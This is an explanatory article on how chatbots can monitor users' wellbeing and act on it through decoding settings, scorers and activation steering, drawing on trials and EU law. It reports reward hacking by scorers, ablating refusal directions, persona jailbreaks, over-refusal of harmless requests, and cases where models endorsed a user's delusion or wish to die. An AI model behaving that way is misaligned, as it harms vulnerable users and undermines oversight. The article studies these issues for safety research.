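The model's instructions distinguish a user's current state from a past or managed one. For example, a user who claims to know that he is "actually dead" gets a risk score of 0.85, while one who mentions a schizophrenia diagnosis and takes medication for it counts as safe.

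The lock is an extreme form of hysteresis, since nothing the user writes can switch it off. This makes sense in a clinic, where someone is responsible for the review. On a general-purpose chatbot with hundreds of millions of users and no assigned clinicians, a false alarm would shut people out indefinitely, so the threshold for a lock would have to be much higher than for a banner. A lock also ends the feedback loop, because the user sends no more messages and the system can't tell whether she called the number or closed the app.

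The safety check receives only the user's current statement, so a request for help with a CV would count as safe whatever had come before it. A message in a private code like the one the Ash user invented would also count as safe. Kamber and colleagues did not evaluate the check's accuracy or the system's safety. They compared the quality of single replies with that of human therapists' replies, and eleven mental-health professionals preferred those written by GPT-5.2.

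### Delay, overcorrection and a signal that the system has changed

To keep the conversation flowing, Mind Companion analyzes each message while generating the reply to it. The analysis takes about two seconds on average and affects only the following reply, so the system always responds to the user's apparent state one message earlier.

Even a short delay can make a feedback loop unstable. Suppose, as a toy example, that a user wants one more unit of support than she is getting, and that the system corrects the whole gap it measures. Without delay, it closes the gap in one step. With a delay of one turn, it adds a unit and then adds another, because it is still reacting to a measurement from before the first correction. The user is then getting one unit too much, and when the system withdraws support, it overshoots in the other direction. The gap runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and so on without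 ever settling. If the system corrects only a quarter of the measured gap each time, the gap shrinks steadily: 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.31, 0.19. Real users are less predictable than this, but a system still needs to make smaller corrections when its measurements arrive later.

The system's own actions also change the signal. A user who is given a crisis line number each time she sounds low may start to sound cheerful, or she may respond with shorter, irritable messages. If the monitor scores those messages as further distress, the system could send the number again and irritate her more.

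This feedback makes ordinary usage records hard to interpret. The system acts on people who seem worse off, so a simple comparison with everyone else would make its actions look harmful. A before-and-after comparison would make them look more helpful than they are, because people who are doing unusually badly tend to improve anyway (regression to the mean). To find out whether a decision rule works, a developer has to randomize some of its decisions.

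### How health researchers test decision rules

Health researchers have faced this problem for years with phone apps that offer help at particular moments, which they call just-in-time adaptive interventions. At each decision point, the app uses recent information about the person, such as a mood rating or a night's sleep, to choose whether to send help and what kind. The standard way to develop the rule for making these choices is a micro-randomized trial, which randomizes each person at every decision point instead of once for the whole study, and measures a near-term outcome each time. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* gives the example of a daily medication reminder, for which a four-month study might randomize each participant over 100 times.

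One of the larger trials followed 1,565 medical interns, doctors in a stressful first year of training, for 26 weeks. In *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns*, NeCamp, Sen and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned each intern every week to receive phone notifications about mood, physical activity or sleep, or to receive none. During a notification week, the app had a 50% chance of sending a message each day. The interns rated their mood daily. The researchers randomized by week rather than by day because they expected busy people to respond to several reminders but not to one.

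They then estimated how the effect of a notification week depended on the intern's mood the week before. In simplified form:

effect of notifications = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × last week's mood

The estimate for *b*₁ was −0.052, so the effect fell by 0.052 points with each additional point of the previous week's average mood. After a week with an average mood of 3, notifications raised mood by 0.19 points. After a week with an average of 9, they lowered it by 0.12. NeCamp and colleagues suggest sending notifications only when the previous week's mood was below 7. The median was 7.33, so an app that messaged everyone would send more than half its notifications to people they did not help.

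A trial of this kind can find a threshold without anyone deciding in advance how bad each kind of error is, because it measures both how much acting helps people who are low and how much it harms people who are not. The effects were small, and the notifications made no detectable difference to long-term mental health. The harm to people who were well is arguably the more useful finding for chatbots, because it shows that even a friendly message can do measurable harm when it is sent on a false alarm.

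A threshold chosen without such a trial can easily be wrong. *Optimizing just-in-time adaptive interventions for interpersonal distress* (Jaremba, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an app that checked on 77 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety four times a day. The app offered a short exercise whenever any of five ratings, such as low mood or feeling criticized, was more than one standard deviation above that person's running average. If the five ratings were independent and normally distributed, at least one would exceed its threshold at 58% of checks. The app made 5,892 offers, and participants ignored 79.3% of them. When participants used an exercise, their ratings had not measurably changed by the next check, about two hours later. Symptoms improved over the trial as a whole, but both groups received exercises, so the improvement may partly reflect expectation.

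People were more likely to ignore the offer when their mood was better, presumably because they saw no need for it, and when their stress was higher. Jaremba and colleagues suggest that acute stress leaves people with too little capacity for a reflective exercise, and recommend simpler help at those moments. A chatbot may therefore need to respond to stronger signs of stress with a shorter reply containing one easy step, although many decision rules assume that a stronger signal calls for more intervention.

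Letting an algorithm learn the decision rule has so far brought little benefit. In *A machine learning-based ecological momentary intervention for mental health promotion in youth*, Rauschenberg, Schirmbeck and colleagues (2026) gave 49 people aged 14 to 25 up to seven exercises a day for 30 days. At each decision point, the study randomly assigned the choice of exercise to either an algorithm or a random draw. The algorithm was a small neural network, retrained every night on that participant's ratings, which forecast how the person would feel over the next day after each possible exercise. Its choices raised people's confidence in handling difficulties by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, and did not improve positive or negative mood. The study excluded anyone with a current mental-health condition, and Rauschenberg and colleagues warn against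 reading it as evidence for use in a crisis.

Sometimes the trial cannot test the rule because the monitor fails. In *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation* (Vinci, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), 38 smokers wore a chest strap and wrist sensors that were meant to trigger help at moments of high distress. The sensors did not detect those moments as planned, so the researchers could analyze only the calmer ones.

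These trials all tested messages or exercises on a phone, so applying their results to a language model's replies is an inference, but the method should transfer. A developer could take conversations whose monitor scores fall near a threshold, randomize whether the chatbot asks how the user is doing, and survey users the next day. The outcome would have to be measured independently of the monitor, or the trial would show only whether users had changed their wording. Withholding a crisis line from a person at clear risk would be unethical, but a trial could compare two ways of offering it.

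### What the rule should aim at

A trial can show which rule best achieves a goal, but somebody has to choose the goal. Many adults might object even to the goal of improving their wellbeing. Someone who asks for help with a CV has not asked for an assessment of her mood. The assessment may be wrong, and if it is right she may prefer to keep her mood private. She also can't examine the rule that the company applies to her. EU lawmakers had similar worries when they restricted emotion recognition at work and in education. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that they did so because it is unreliable and intrusive, and because employees and students are in a weak position. A chatbot's user can leave more easily than an employee can, although this is less true of someone who has come to depend on the chatbot.

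A chatbot arguably cannot avoid reading moods, because its internal representations register the emotional content of a message anyway and a tactful answer depends on it. This supports using the user's mood to shape the answer, but it does not justify a separate risk score that the company stores or uses to contact someone else.

Another reply is that danger can justify interfering. A person in an acute crisis may be glad afterward that somebody interfered, and laws in some US states already require companion chatbots to respond to suicidal users. The argument is much weaker for states that develop slowly, such as growing dependence, because the user has weeks to form her own view and may reasonably decide that she likes talking to the chatbot.

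Consent is a partial solution. Users could choose in advance, while they are well, what the system should do if they later seem unwell, and name a relative for it to contact. Some of the people most at risk would decline. Telling users when the system intervenes would still address at least part of the complaint, because much of the anger when ChatGPT moved users to another model in 2025 was about not being told.

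The threshold formula can account for the objection. Its simple form assigns no harm to a correct intervention. If intervening harms the user's autonomy by an amount A whether or not the monitor is right, the threshold rises to (C_false + A) / (C_false + C_miss). With A at 20, the alert to a relative would require a probability of 40% instead of 20%. With A at 1, the banner would require 2% instead of 1%. If A is as large as C_miss, the system should never act. By this measure, the objection is strong against hidden or drastic actions and weak against a visible banner that the user can ignore.

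The goal also matters because the same control loop can serve aims other than the user's wellbeing. A company could use the same monitor and mechanisms to increase engagement, the time people spend with the product. Loneliness would then be a sign that warmth will prolong the session. "I should go to bed" would be a sign that the user is about to leave, and the rule might trigger a personal question. In the threshold formula, a miss would be a user who logged off. An outsider who saw only the replies might not notice the different goal, because a kind question at midnight can serve either one.

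Jaremba and colleagues recommend tracking engagement alongside clinical results, since an exercise can't help people who ignore it. But making engagement the target is dangerous, especially as heavier use was associated with less socializing in the ChatGPT trial. An auditor would therefore need to see which outcome the company used to tune its rule.

### What EU law covers

The EU's AI Act regulates emotion inference according to the data it uses. It defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data", meaning data from the technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Commission's guidelines on the Act's prohibitions explicitly exclude inferences from written text from the ban. The legal blog Technology's Legal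 Edge (2025) notes that keystrokes do count as biometric data. The rules on emotion recognition therefore cover a monitor that infers a user's mood from how she types, but not one that analyzes only what she types.

The rules also cover inferring emotion from tone of voice and, in an example from the law firm Stephenson Harwood, a wearable device that infers mood. They probably wouldn't cover Mind Companion, because it transcribes speech and scores only the words. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, notes that a company can't avoid the rules by calling an inferred emotion an "attitude".

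For systems that the definition covers, the position in December 2026 is as follows:

- **Work and education.** The Act bans inferring emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. General monitoring for stress or burnout does not qualify for the exception.
- **Everywhere else.** Since August 2, 2026, whoever operates the system has had to tell people that they are exposed to it. Guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July add that the notice need not give the reasons for using the system.
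- **High-risk duties.** The Act classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings further requirements. An amendment that took effect on July 27, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports, delayed many of these. The law firm Paul, Weiss gives the new date for emotion recognition as December 2, 2027.

Users of a text chatbot must be told that it is an AI, but the rules on emotion recognition do not require telling them that it is estimating their mood. Data protection law still applies to the conversation. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ordered a bank to stop analyzing emotions in recorded calls, even though it treated the recordings as ordinary personal data rather than biometric data.

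The Act's bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities do not depend on biometric data either. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that enforcement of these bans was to begin on August 2. They are the part of the Act most likely to apply to a text chatbot that uses signs of loneliness to keep people talking, but a regulator would have to show that the practice caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

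## Changing the decoding settings

The simplest way to act on a wellbeing signal is to change the decoding settings, the numbers that control how software turns a model's probabilities into text. A decision rule can change them for one reply and restore them for the next with almost no extra computation. But they are imprecise because they apply to every token in the reply, regardless of content.

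### Temperature

Before each token, the network gives every possible next token a score, or logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities after dividing each one by a number, the temperature *T*. If *z* is a token's logit, then:

probability of the token = exp(*z* / *T*) / (sum of exp(*z* / *T*) over all tokens)

Suppose the reply in the CV case can open with only three words, whose logits are 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first word has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 67%.

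| Opening word | Logit | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Here", leading to a revised CV | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| "Before", leading to a question about her sleep | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| "If", leading to a crisis line | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

The order is the same in every column. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that temperature changes how often the model departs from its most likely reply, not what the model has learned. If this user needs the question about her sleep, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 halves her chance of getting it. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), so she always gets the CV.

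A developer might still lower the temperature whenever the monitor raises a flag, to make strange replies rarer. This makes sense if the model's usual reply is good. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, using a checklist that clinicians had revised for each conversation. Every model ran at the lowest temperature it would accept, which was 0 for 18 of them. The median model met 71.4% of the checklist by weight, but only 46.0% of the items on de-escalation. Even when a model met every item on recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one item on getting help 35.3% of the time, though most of those conversations still pointed to some human help. The study did not compare temperatures, but the temperature could not be lowered any further for the models already at 0.

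Setting the temperature to 0 does not make replies repeatable. Rein and colleagues ran each model three times, and no model gave the same final reply word for word in more than 10.2% of conversations. A developer who tests a reply at temperature 0 therefore can't assume that users will get the same one. Greedy decoding can also amplify repetition, so someone who confides in a chatbot every night could keep getting the same stilted words of comfort.

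Raising the temperature makes a model produce less likely replies more often, including nonsense. If it raises the risk of a badly chosen token from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, for example, the chance of at least one such token in a 400-token reply rises from 4% to 33%. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) limited OpenAI's models to a temperature of 1.8, on a scale that runs to 2, because too many replies above that were garbled. Below the limit, usually fewer than 5% were garbled, and the researchers asked again when that happened. A live chatbot would have to catch a garbled reply before a distressed user saw it.

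Within the usable range, temperature may matter less than its prominence suggests. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared models' answers about emotions with human cultural norms and found that changing the temperature made little practical difference. Most answers clustered around the same ratings at every setting. However, the questions used a numbered scale, and free-text replies have far more room to vary.

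No published study appears to have tested how temperature affects replies to people in crisis, or to have tied any decoding setting to a user's emotional state. The closest is *Aura*, which uses a webcam to estimate whether a learner is engaged, confused, frustrated or bored, and can change its style of explanation at the end of a sentence. It does this by switching additional weights, and its temperature stays at 0.7. In a test with 20 people, it cut interaction time by 21% compared with ordinary models.

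### Top-p, token penalties and length limits

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p* and discards the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens. In the CV example at temperature 1, "Here" and "Before" have a combined probability of 91%. With top-p at 0.9, the software discards "If", so the reply cannot open with the crisis line. Discarding unlikely tokens usually prevents nonsense, but it can remove an appropriate reply that the model rarely gives.

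Token penalties discourage repetition. A frequency penalty *f* lowers a token's logit each time the token appears, while a presence penalty *r* lowers it once, after the first appearance. For a token that has already appeared *c* times, where *c* is at least 1:

new logit = old logit − *f* × *c* − *r*

A penalty could stop a chatbot from expressing sympathy in the same words every time. But the formula treats a stock phrase the same way as a fact that the user needs to see again. Suppose that the next token should be the helpline number 988, which has a logit of 2, and that the only two alternatives have logits of 1 and 0. If the number has already appeared three times and *f* is 0.5, its logit falls to 0.5 and its probability drops from 67% to 31%, so the model would probably write something else instead.

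Someone under acute stress may manage only one easy step, so a short reply might help. Asking the model to be brief is a better way to get one than setting a length limit. A length limit only stops the text when the tokens run out, possibly in the middle of a sentence, and can cut off a helpline number in the last paragraph.

A token limit is harder to set for models that reason before answering, because their reasoning counts toward it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that a small limit can end the response before any text appears. Rein and colleagues first set a limit of 4,096 tokens, which cut off 170 of 113,027 replies, all from the three wordiest models. After they raised the limit for those models, the limits cut off only 10 of 118,198 replies.

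Shorter replies may also contain less help. In *DistressBench*, longer replies to the same conversation tended to score higher (correlation 0.43). The link was stronger for compassion (0.40) than for practical resources (0.19), and almost absent for avoiding harmful content (−0.04). But replies were scored against a checklist, which gives longer ones more chances to earn credit. The top-scoring model wrote a median of 747 words, which a person in distress may not finish.

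### Frontier models are dropping these settings

Many outside developers can no longer change the temperature of the newest models:

- **OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless they turn the model's reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow this, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.
- **Anthropic.** The migration guide says to omit temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Fable 5.2.
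- **Google.** Google (2026) deprecated the same three settings on July 21, and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove them.

According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), developers who still set token penalties with Gemini 3.6 Flash get an error, but the service ignores a custom temperature. A decision rule could therefore lower the temperature at every flag, and log each change, without affecting any reply.

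The companies can presumably still adjust these settings inside their own products, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model. Outside developers instead get a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI lets them change it during a conversation, so a decision rule could increase reasoning when the wellbeing signal worsens. More reasoning usually means a longer wait, and Google recommends its low setting for real-time chat. None of these guides covers whether extra reasoning improves replies to people in distress.

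### Scoring the candidates with a second model

A stronger group of methods uses a second model to score the first model's possible outputs. Unlike changing the temperature, these methods can turn an unlikely reply into the most likely one.

In best-of-*n* selection, the user receives the highest-scoring of *n* complete replies. If each reply has probability *q* of being good and the scorer always scores good replies above bad ones, the user gets a good reply with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With eight replies, this probability is 57% when *q* is 10%, but only 8% when *q* is 1%.

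The cost grows with the number of candidates. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, one 500-token reply costs 2 cents and sixteen cost 32 cents, excluding reasoning and input tokens. The user also can't start reading while the model writes, because the scorer needs the finished replies. If the model writes the candidates in parallel, the user waits for the slowest one to finish and then for the scoring.

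Reward-guided decoding, also known as controlled decoding, applies the scorer at each token instead. In a common form, the software adds the scorer's rating to the model's own preference:

adjusted score = log(model's probability for the token) + *w* × (rating of the text with that token added)

The weight *w* sets how strongly the scorer influences the reply. The software then uses the adjusted scores to choose an opening, for instance by converting them to probabilities with softmax. If the scorer rates "Before" 2 and the other two openings 0, a *w* of 1 raises the probability of "Before" from 24% to 71%. A *w* of 3 raises it above 99%, so the first model's scores hardly affect the choice.

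This method can show the reply as it is written, but each token takes longer to generate. If the scorer rates ten candidates for each of 400 tokens, it produces 4,000 ratings. It also has to judge unfinished sentences. For example, "You could take" might continue with "a walk" or with a suggestion to overdose. Some versions train the scorer to predict how good the finished reply will be.

Contrastive decoding compares two sets of probabilities and favors the tokens with the highest probability in the first set relative to the second. The second set usually comes from a weaker model, but it can come from the same model with different instructions. For example, a developer could run a model once with instructions to attend to the user's mood and once without. Suppose that "Here" has a probability of 67% with the instructions and 80% without them, while "Before" has 24% and 6%. The ratios are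 0.84 for "Here" and 4 for "Before", so the software chooses "Before". It must first discard very unlikely tokens, or it would choose a nonsense word that rises from 0.001% to 0.02%, a ratio of 20. Running the model twice roughly doubles the computation.

An outside developer may be unable to use the token-level methods, which need the model's probabilities. OpenAI withholds those probabilities for GPT-6 models whenever reasoning is on. Best-of-*n* needs only finished text, but Gemini 3 and later models can't return several candidates for one request, so the developer has to send a separate request for each candidate.

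### When the scorer is wrong

Choosing the highest-scoring reply also favors replies that the scorer overrates. Suppose the candidates' quality and the scorer's random errors are normally distributed with the same spread. The best-scoring of 16 candidates will then score about 2.5 standard deviations of quality above average, but its actual quality will be only about 1.25 standard deviations above average, so half of the apparent improvement is error. The user still gains in this case, because the errors are random. But if the scorer consistently favors some bad feature of a reply, choosing from more candidates can make the replies worse.

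*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) demonstrates this with ARGS, a reward-guided method from 2024. The problem did not appear at a low weight (0.5). At higher weights, the average rating rose, but the replies' win-or-tie rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell below 40%. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises without the reply getting better. Training a model on a flawed score can also cause it. Capping the rating that any one token could earn prevented reward hacking even at a higher weight, as long as the cap was tight enough. But a cap also limits how much a good scorer can help, because it keeps the reply close to what the model would have written without guidance.

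A scorer might wrongly reward some features of a reply to a distressed user, such as length. When the same model answered the same *DistressBench* conversation three times, its longer attempts tended to score higher (correlation 0.26). Best-of-*n* selection with a similar checklist would therefore lean toward the longest candidate.

A general-purpose model may also be a poor scorer if the developer asks only which reply is better. Rein and colleagues showed each of 22 models pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was the model's own and missed a checklist item, and the other had been revised by a clinician and met it. For 85% of the missed items by weight, the model could identify the reply that met the item when given the item's wording, but did not choose that reply when asked which message was better. A scorer for crisis replies should therefore use explicit criteria.

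Someone still has to choose those criteria well. The models often gave reasons for their omissions, and the study could not determine whether the models or the clinicians were right. Clinicians' willingness to send a reply was only weakly related to its checklist score. The replies they would send met 66.5% of the checklist items, and the others met 58.2%.

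## Steering the model's activations

Steering alters the activations from which the network computes its probabilities, whereas decoding settings take effect after those probabilities are computed. A developer can use steering to make a warm or cautious reply likely even if the model would rarely write one otherwise. It needs no second model and little extra computation, but its side effects are hard to predict.

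### How a steering vector works

A developer starts with two sets of examples that differ in one respect, such as warm and cold replies to the same messages. The model processes both sets while software records the activations at one layer, usually thousands of numbers per token. The steering vector is the average activation for the warm set minus the average for the cold set.

Suppose a toy model has only two numbers per token. Its warm replies average (4, 1) and its cold replies average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 0), and scaling it to a length of 1 gives the direction (1, 0). The first number measures warmth and the second measures something else.

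In practice, sets of examples differ in more than one respect. Sofroniew and colleagues found that features unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced readings from Claude's emotion vectors. To reduce this influence, they ran the model on emotionally neutral text, found the main directions in which its activations varied, and removed those directions from the vectors.

A developer can add a multiple of a direction to the activation, remove the activation's component along that direction, or keep that component above a minimum. Let *h* be the activation, *v* the direction and *h*·*v* the component of *h* along *v*. In the toy model, *h*·*v* is the first number.

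| Operation | Formula | Starting from (3, 1) | Starting from (5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add −2 | *h* − 2*v* | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Remove the component | *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Set a floor of 4 | *h* + max(4 − *h*·*v*, 0)*v* | (4, 1) | (5, 1) |

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, however warm the reply already was. Removal sets the value along the direction to 0, which erases the difference between the two starting points. That value is colder than the average cold reply, so removing a direction is not the same as setting it to neutral. Researchers have used removal mainly to stop models from refusing requests, including in replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. A floor changes only the activations that fall below it.

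The later layers then continue from the altered numbers, and the software usually repeats the change for every token. Too small a change has no effect, and too large a change makes the text incoherent. Researchers measure the strength of the change on different scales. Sofroniew and colleagues measured it relative to the average size of the activations at that layer. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a strength of 1 moves the average example without a behavior onto the average example with it, which in the toy model would mean adding 3. Developers can't use either scale to predict how a particular reply will change, so they find workable strengths and layers by trial and error.

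Steering requires access to the model's internals, so most published experiments use open-weight models, which are smaller and less capable than the best commercial ones.

### An early dashboard for the model's picture of its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot, built by researchers at Harvard and Google, that both reads and steers the model's activations. Trained probes estimated the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Meta's Llama 2, and a panel next to the chat displayed the estimates. If the user corrected one, the software steered the activations toward the corrected value and the model answered again.

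The team trained two kinds of probe for each attribute, one on a sentence added to the conversation, "I think the age of this user is", and the other on the end of the user's request. The probes on the added sentence identified the attributes slightly better (94–98% accuracy, against 91–96%). But the probes on the request made better steering vectors, changing the answers in the intended direction for 93–100% of test questions, compared with 80–93%. A developer with a good probe for distress therefore can't assume that the same direction will work for steering.

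Steering also changed the content of answers in ways no one had asked for. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and claimed there were none. One of the 19 people who tried the dashboard did the same while planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. The dashboard did not cover emotional states, but by analogy, if a developer steered a model to represent a user as fragile, its answers might become gentler and might also leave out information.

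The estimates were also less accurate for women than for men, at 58.6% and 70.4% across all turns. Five participants said it was uncomfortable to see what the model had inferred about them, but participants as a group strongly wanted to be able to see and correct it. A system that steered on a hidden estimate of a user's mental health would not let the user do either.

### Steering only when a probe calls for it

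The dashboard left the decision to the user. Conditional steering automates it with a gate, a number *g* between 0 and 1 that depends on the current activations:

new *h* = *h* + *α* × *g* × *v*

Here *α* is the full steering strength. A probe or similar measurement supplies *g*, so the monitor, the decision rule and the control mechanism all run inside the model.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used a gate that turns steering on or off. They made a refusal vector, and a condition vector from 4,050 harmful requests and a matching set of harmless ones. When the similarity between the model's activations and the condition vector crosses a threshold, the software adds the refusal vector for the rest of the reply. A model steered without the gate refused to name two countries that use the euro. When the gate was used, nearly all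 the extra refusals were of harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8%, 90.7% | 0%, 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1%, 86.2% | 5.2%, 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3%, 83.3% | 1.0%, 2.4% |

About half of the test requests were harmful. If only 100 in 100,000 were harmful, the gate would add 64 correct refusals and about 1,400 mistaken ones at the rates for Hermes 2 Pro. Mistakes would matter less if the vector only made replies gentler.

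A gate can also apply steering at partial strength. DSAS, a method from 2025, uses the probe's output as *g*, so a score of 0.4 applies 40% of the full strength. This suits an uncertain signal such as the one in the CV case. But the probe's scores for ordinary conversations are rarely exactly zero, so DSAS would slightly steer the model's responses to most users, who don't need it.

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) compared these gates on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Without steering, Google's Gemma 3 4B wrote toxic continuations 6.5% of the time. Under a fixed limit on the model's loss of general ability, the all-or-nothing gate reduced this to 3.7% and the partial gate to 3.5%. For the same reduction in toxicity, both gates harmed the model's fluency less than constant steering did.

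An added check on each number in the activation lets the software change that number only if it reliably distinguishes toxic from non-toxic text and its current value looks more like the toxic examples. Together with the partial gate, this check reduced toxic continuations to 0.48%. The check works because much of an ordinary steering vector changes numbers that are unrelated to the problem or already where they should be.

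These gates respond to a request or to the text the model is writing. Neither study tried a gate for the user's state, which is harder to infer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* also warns that thresholds are not comparable between familiar and unfamiliar data, so the threshold of such a gate might be wrong for real users. And if the probe reads a layer after the steered one, it measures the vector's effect along with the user's words, so the signal could improve before the user has received the response.

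### Keeping the model close to its usual character

Activation capping monitors the model, so it doesn't need to infer the user's state. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models answer the same questions as themselves and as up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for a model's normal answers minus the average for its answers fully in character. A low value along this axis means the model is writing less like its usual self and more like another character.

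To find out when this happens, the researchers had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The value stayed in the normal range during coding and writing help but fell well below it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's value, and the lowest values followed messages that included vulnerable personal disclosures, among other types. In a separate test, models whose first reply was further from the usual character tended to give more harmful answers to the next question (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

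Capping keeps the value from falling below a minimum, using the same formula as in the toy model. Lu and colleagues set the minimum at the 25th percentile of the values from a large collection of normal and in-character answers, which is close to the average for normal answers. They applied capping at every token, in 8 of the 64 layers of Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

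Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in a test with 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks told the model to play a character. Capping did not lower scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

The evidence for users in a vulnerable state comes from a few case studies. In one, a simulated user became convinced he was uncovering the chatbot's consciousness and mentioned that his family was worried. Qwen told him he wasn't losing touch with reality, but with capping it gave measured answers about its consciousness. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it identified signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. Lu and colleagues do not claim that the capped replies were the best possible.

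The capped conversations reuse the same user messages, so no user, real or simulated, reacted to the improved replies. These cases show that capping can change the model's side of a conversation that is going wrong. Any effect on the user's next message, and so on the closed loop, is an inference.

Like other methods that monitor the chatbot instead of the user, capping has no effect when the model misses something about the user but otherwise behaves normally. It would probably not change the reply in the CV case, because practical tasks keep a model in its usual character.

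The floor also depends on the language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the axis separately for 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B and compared the axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The axes from two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.97. The similarity to the English axis was 0.91 for the Spanish axis but only 0.38 for the Swahili axis.

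The model's average normal answer was above the English floor only in English. In the other 30 languages, capping would alter the model's ordinary state, most strongly in languages with little text on the web. For someone writing in Swahili, the cap would almost always be active, though it is meant for unusual situations. Yoo and colleagues did not test how this affects the replies, but they suggest setting a separate floor for each language. The choice of axis mattered less. In a jailbreak test, steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful answers than using the English axis.

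### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured how steering affects people, which none of the experiments above did. Their two randomized trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, involved 3,534 UK adults. The trials used Llama 3.1 70B, steered along a scale from relationship-avoiding to relationship-seeking. At the relationship-seeking end, the chatbot joked, displayed emotions, claimed to have lived experience and shared more about itself as the conversation went on.

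The vector was learned from almost 16,000 pairs of replies, not computed as a simple difference between averages. Training adjusted it until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply in each pair more likely and subtracting it made the other reply more likely. The trials used five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0 (unsteered), 0.5 and 1.

The researchers chose steering over written instructions partly because participants could not easily undo it. In a test, simulated users asked the chatbot mid-conversation to change its style, for example to talk like a close friend. At steering strengths of −1.5 and 1.5, the steered model's score for relationship-seeking moved by less than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. The scores of models following written instructions moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points.

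In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a steering strength, a subject (personal and emotional topics or UK policy) and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The table gives the main trial's results as the difference between the relationship-seeking strengths (0.5 and 1) and the relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1).

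| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points, no clear difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (separation distress) | +6.0 points |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 points |
| Regarding it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points |
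| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations, no clear difference |

Over the month, people came to like the warm chatbot less and the cold one more. Separation distress, a sign of attachment, still rose by about 1.9 points a week across all settings, and faster with relationship-seeking ones, although most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. People also felt less and less understood.

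Kirk and colleagues compared changes in each participant's liking for the chatbot and distress at being separated from it. In 23% of participants, liking fell while distress rose, which the researchers consider a possible sign of developing dependency. They estimate one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for every 11 when relationship-seeking was combined with emotional topics.

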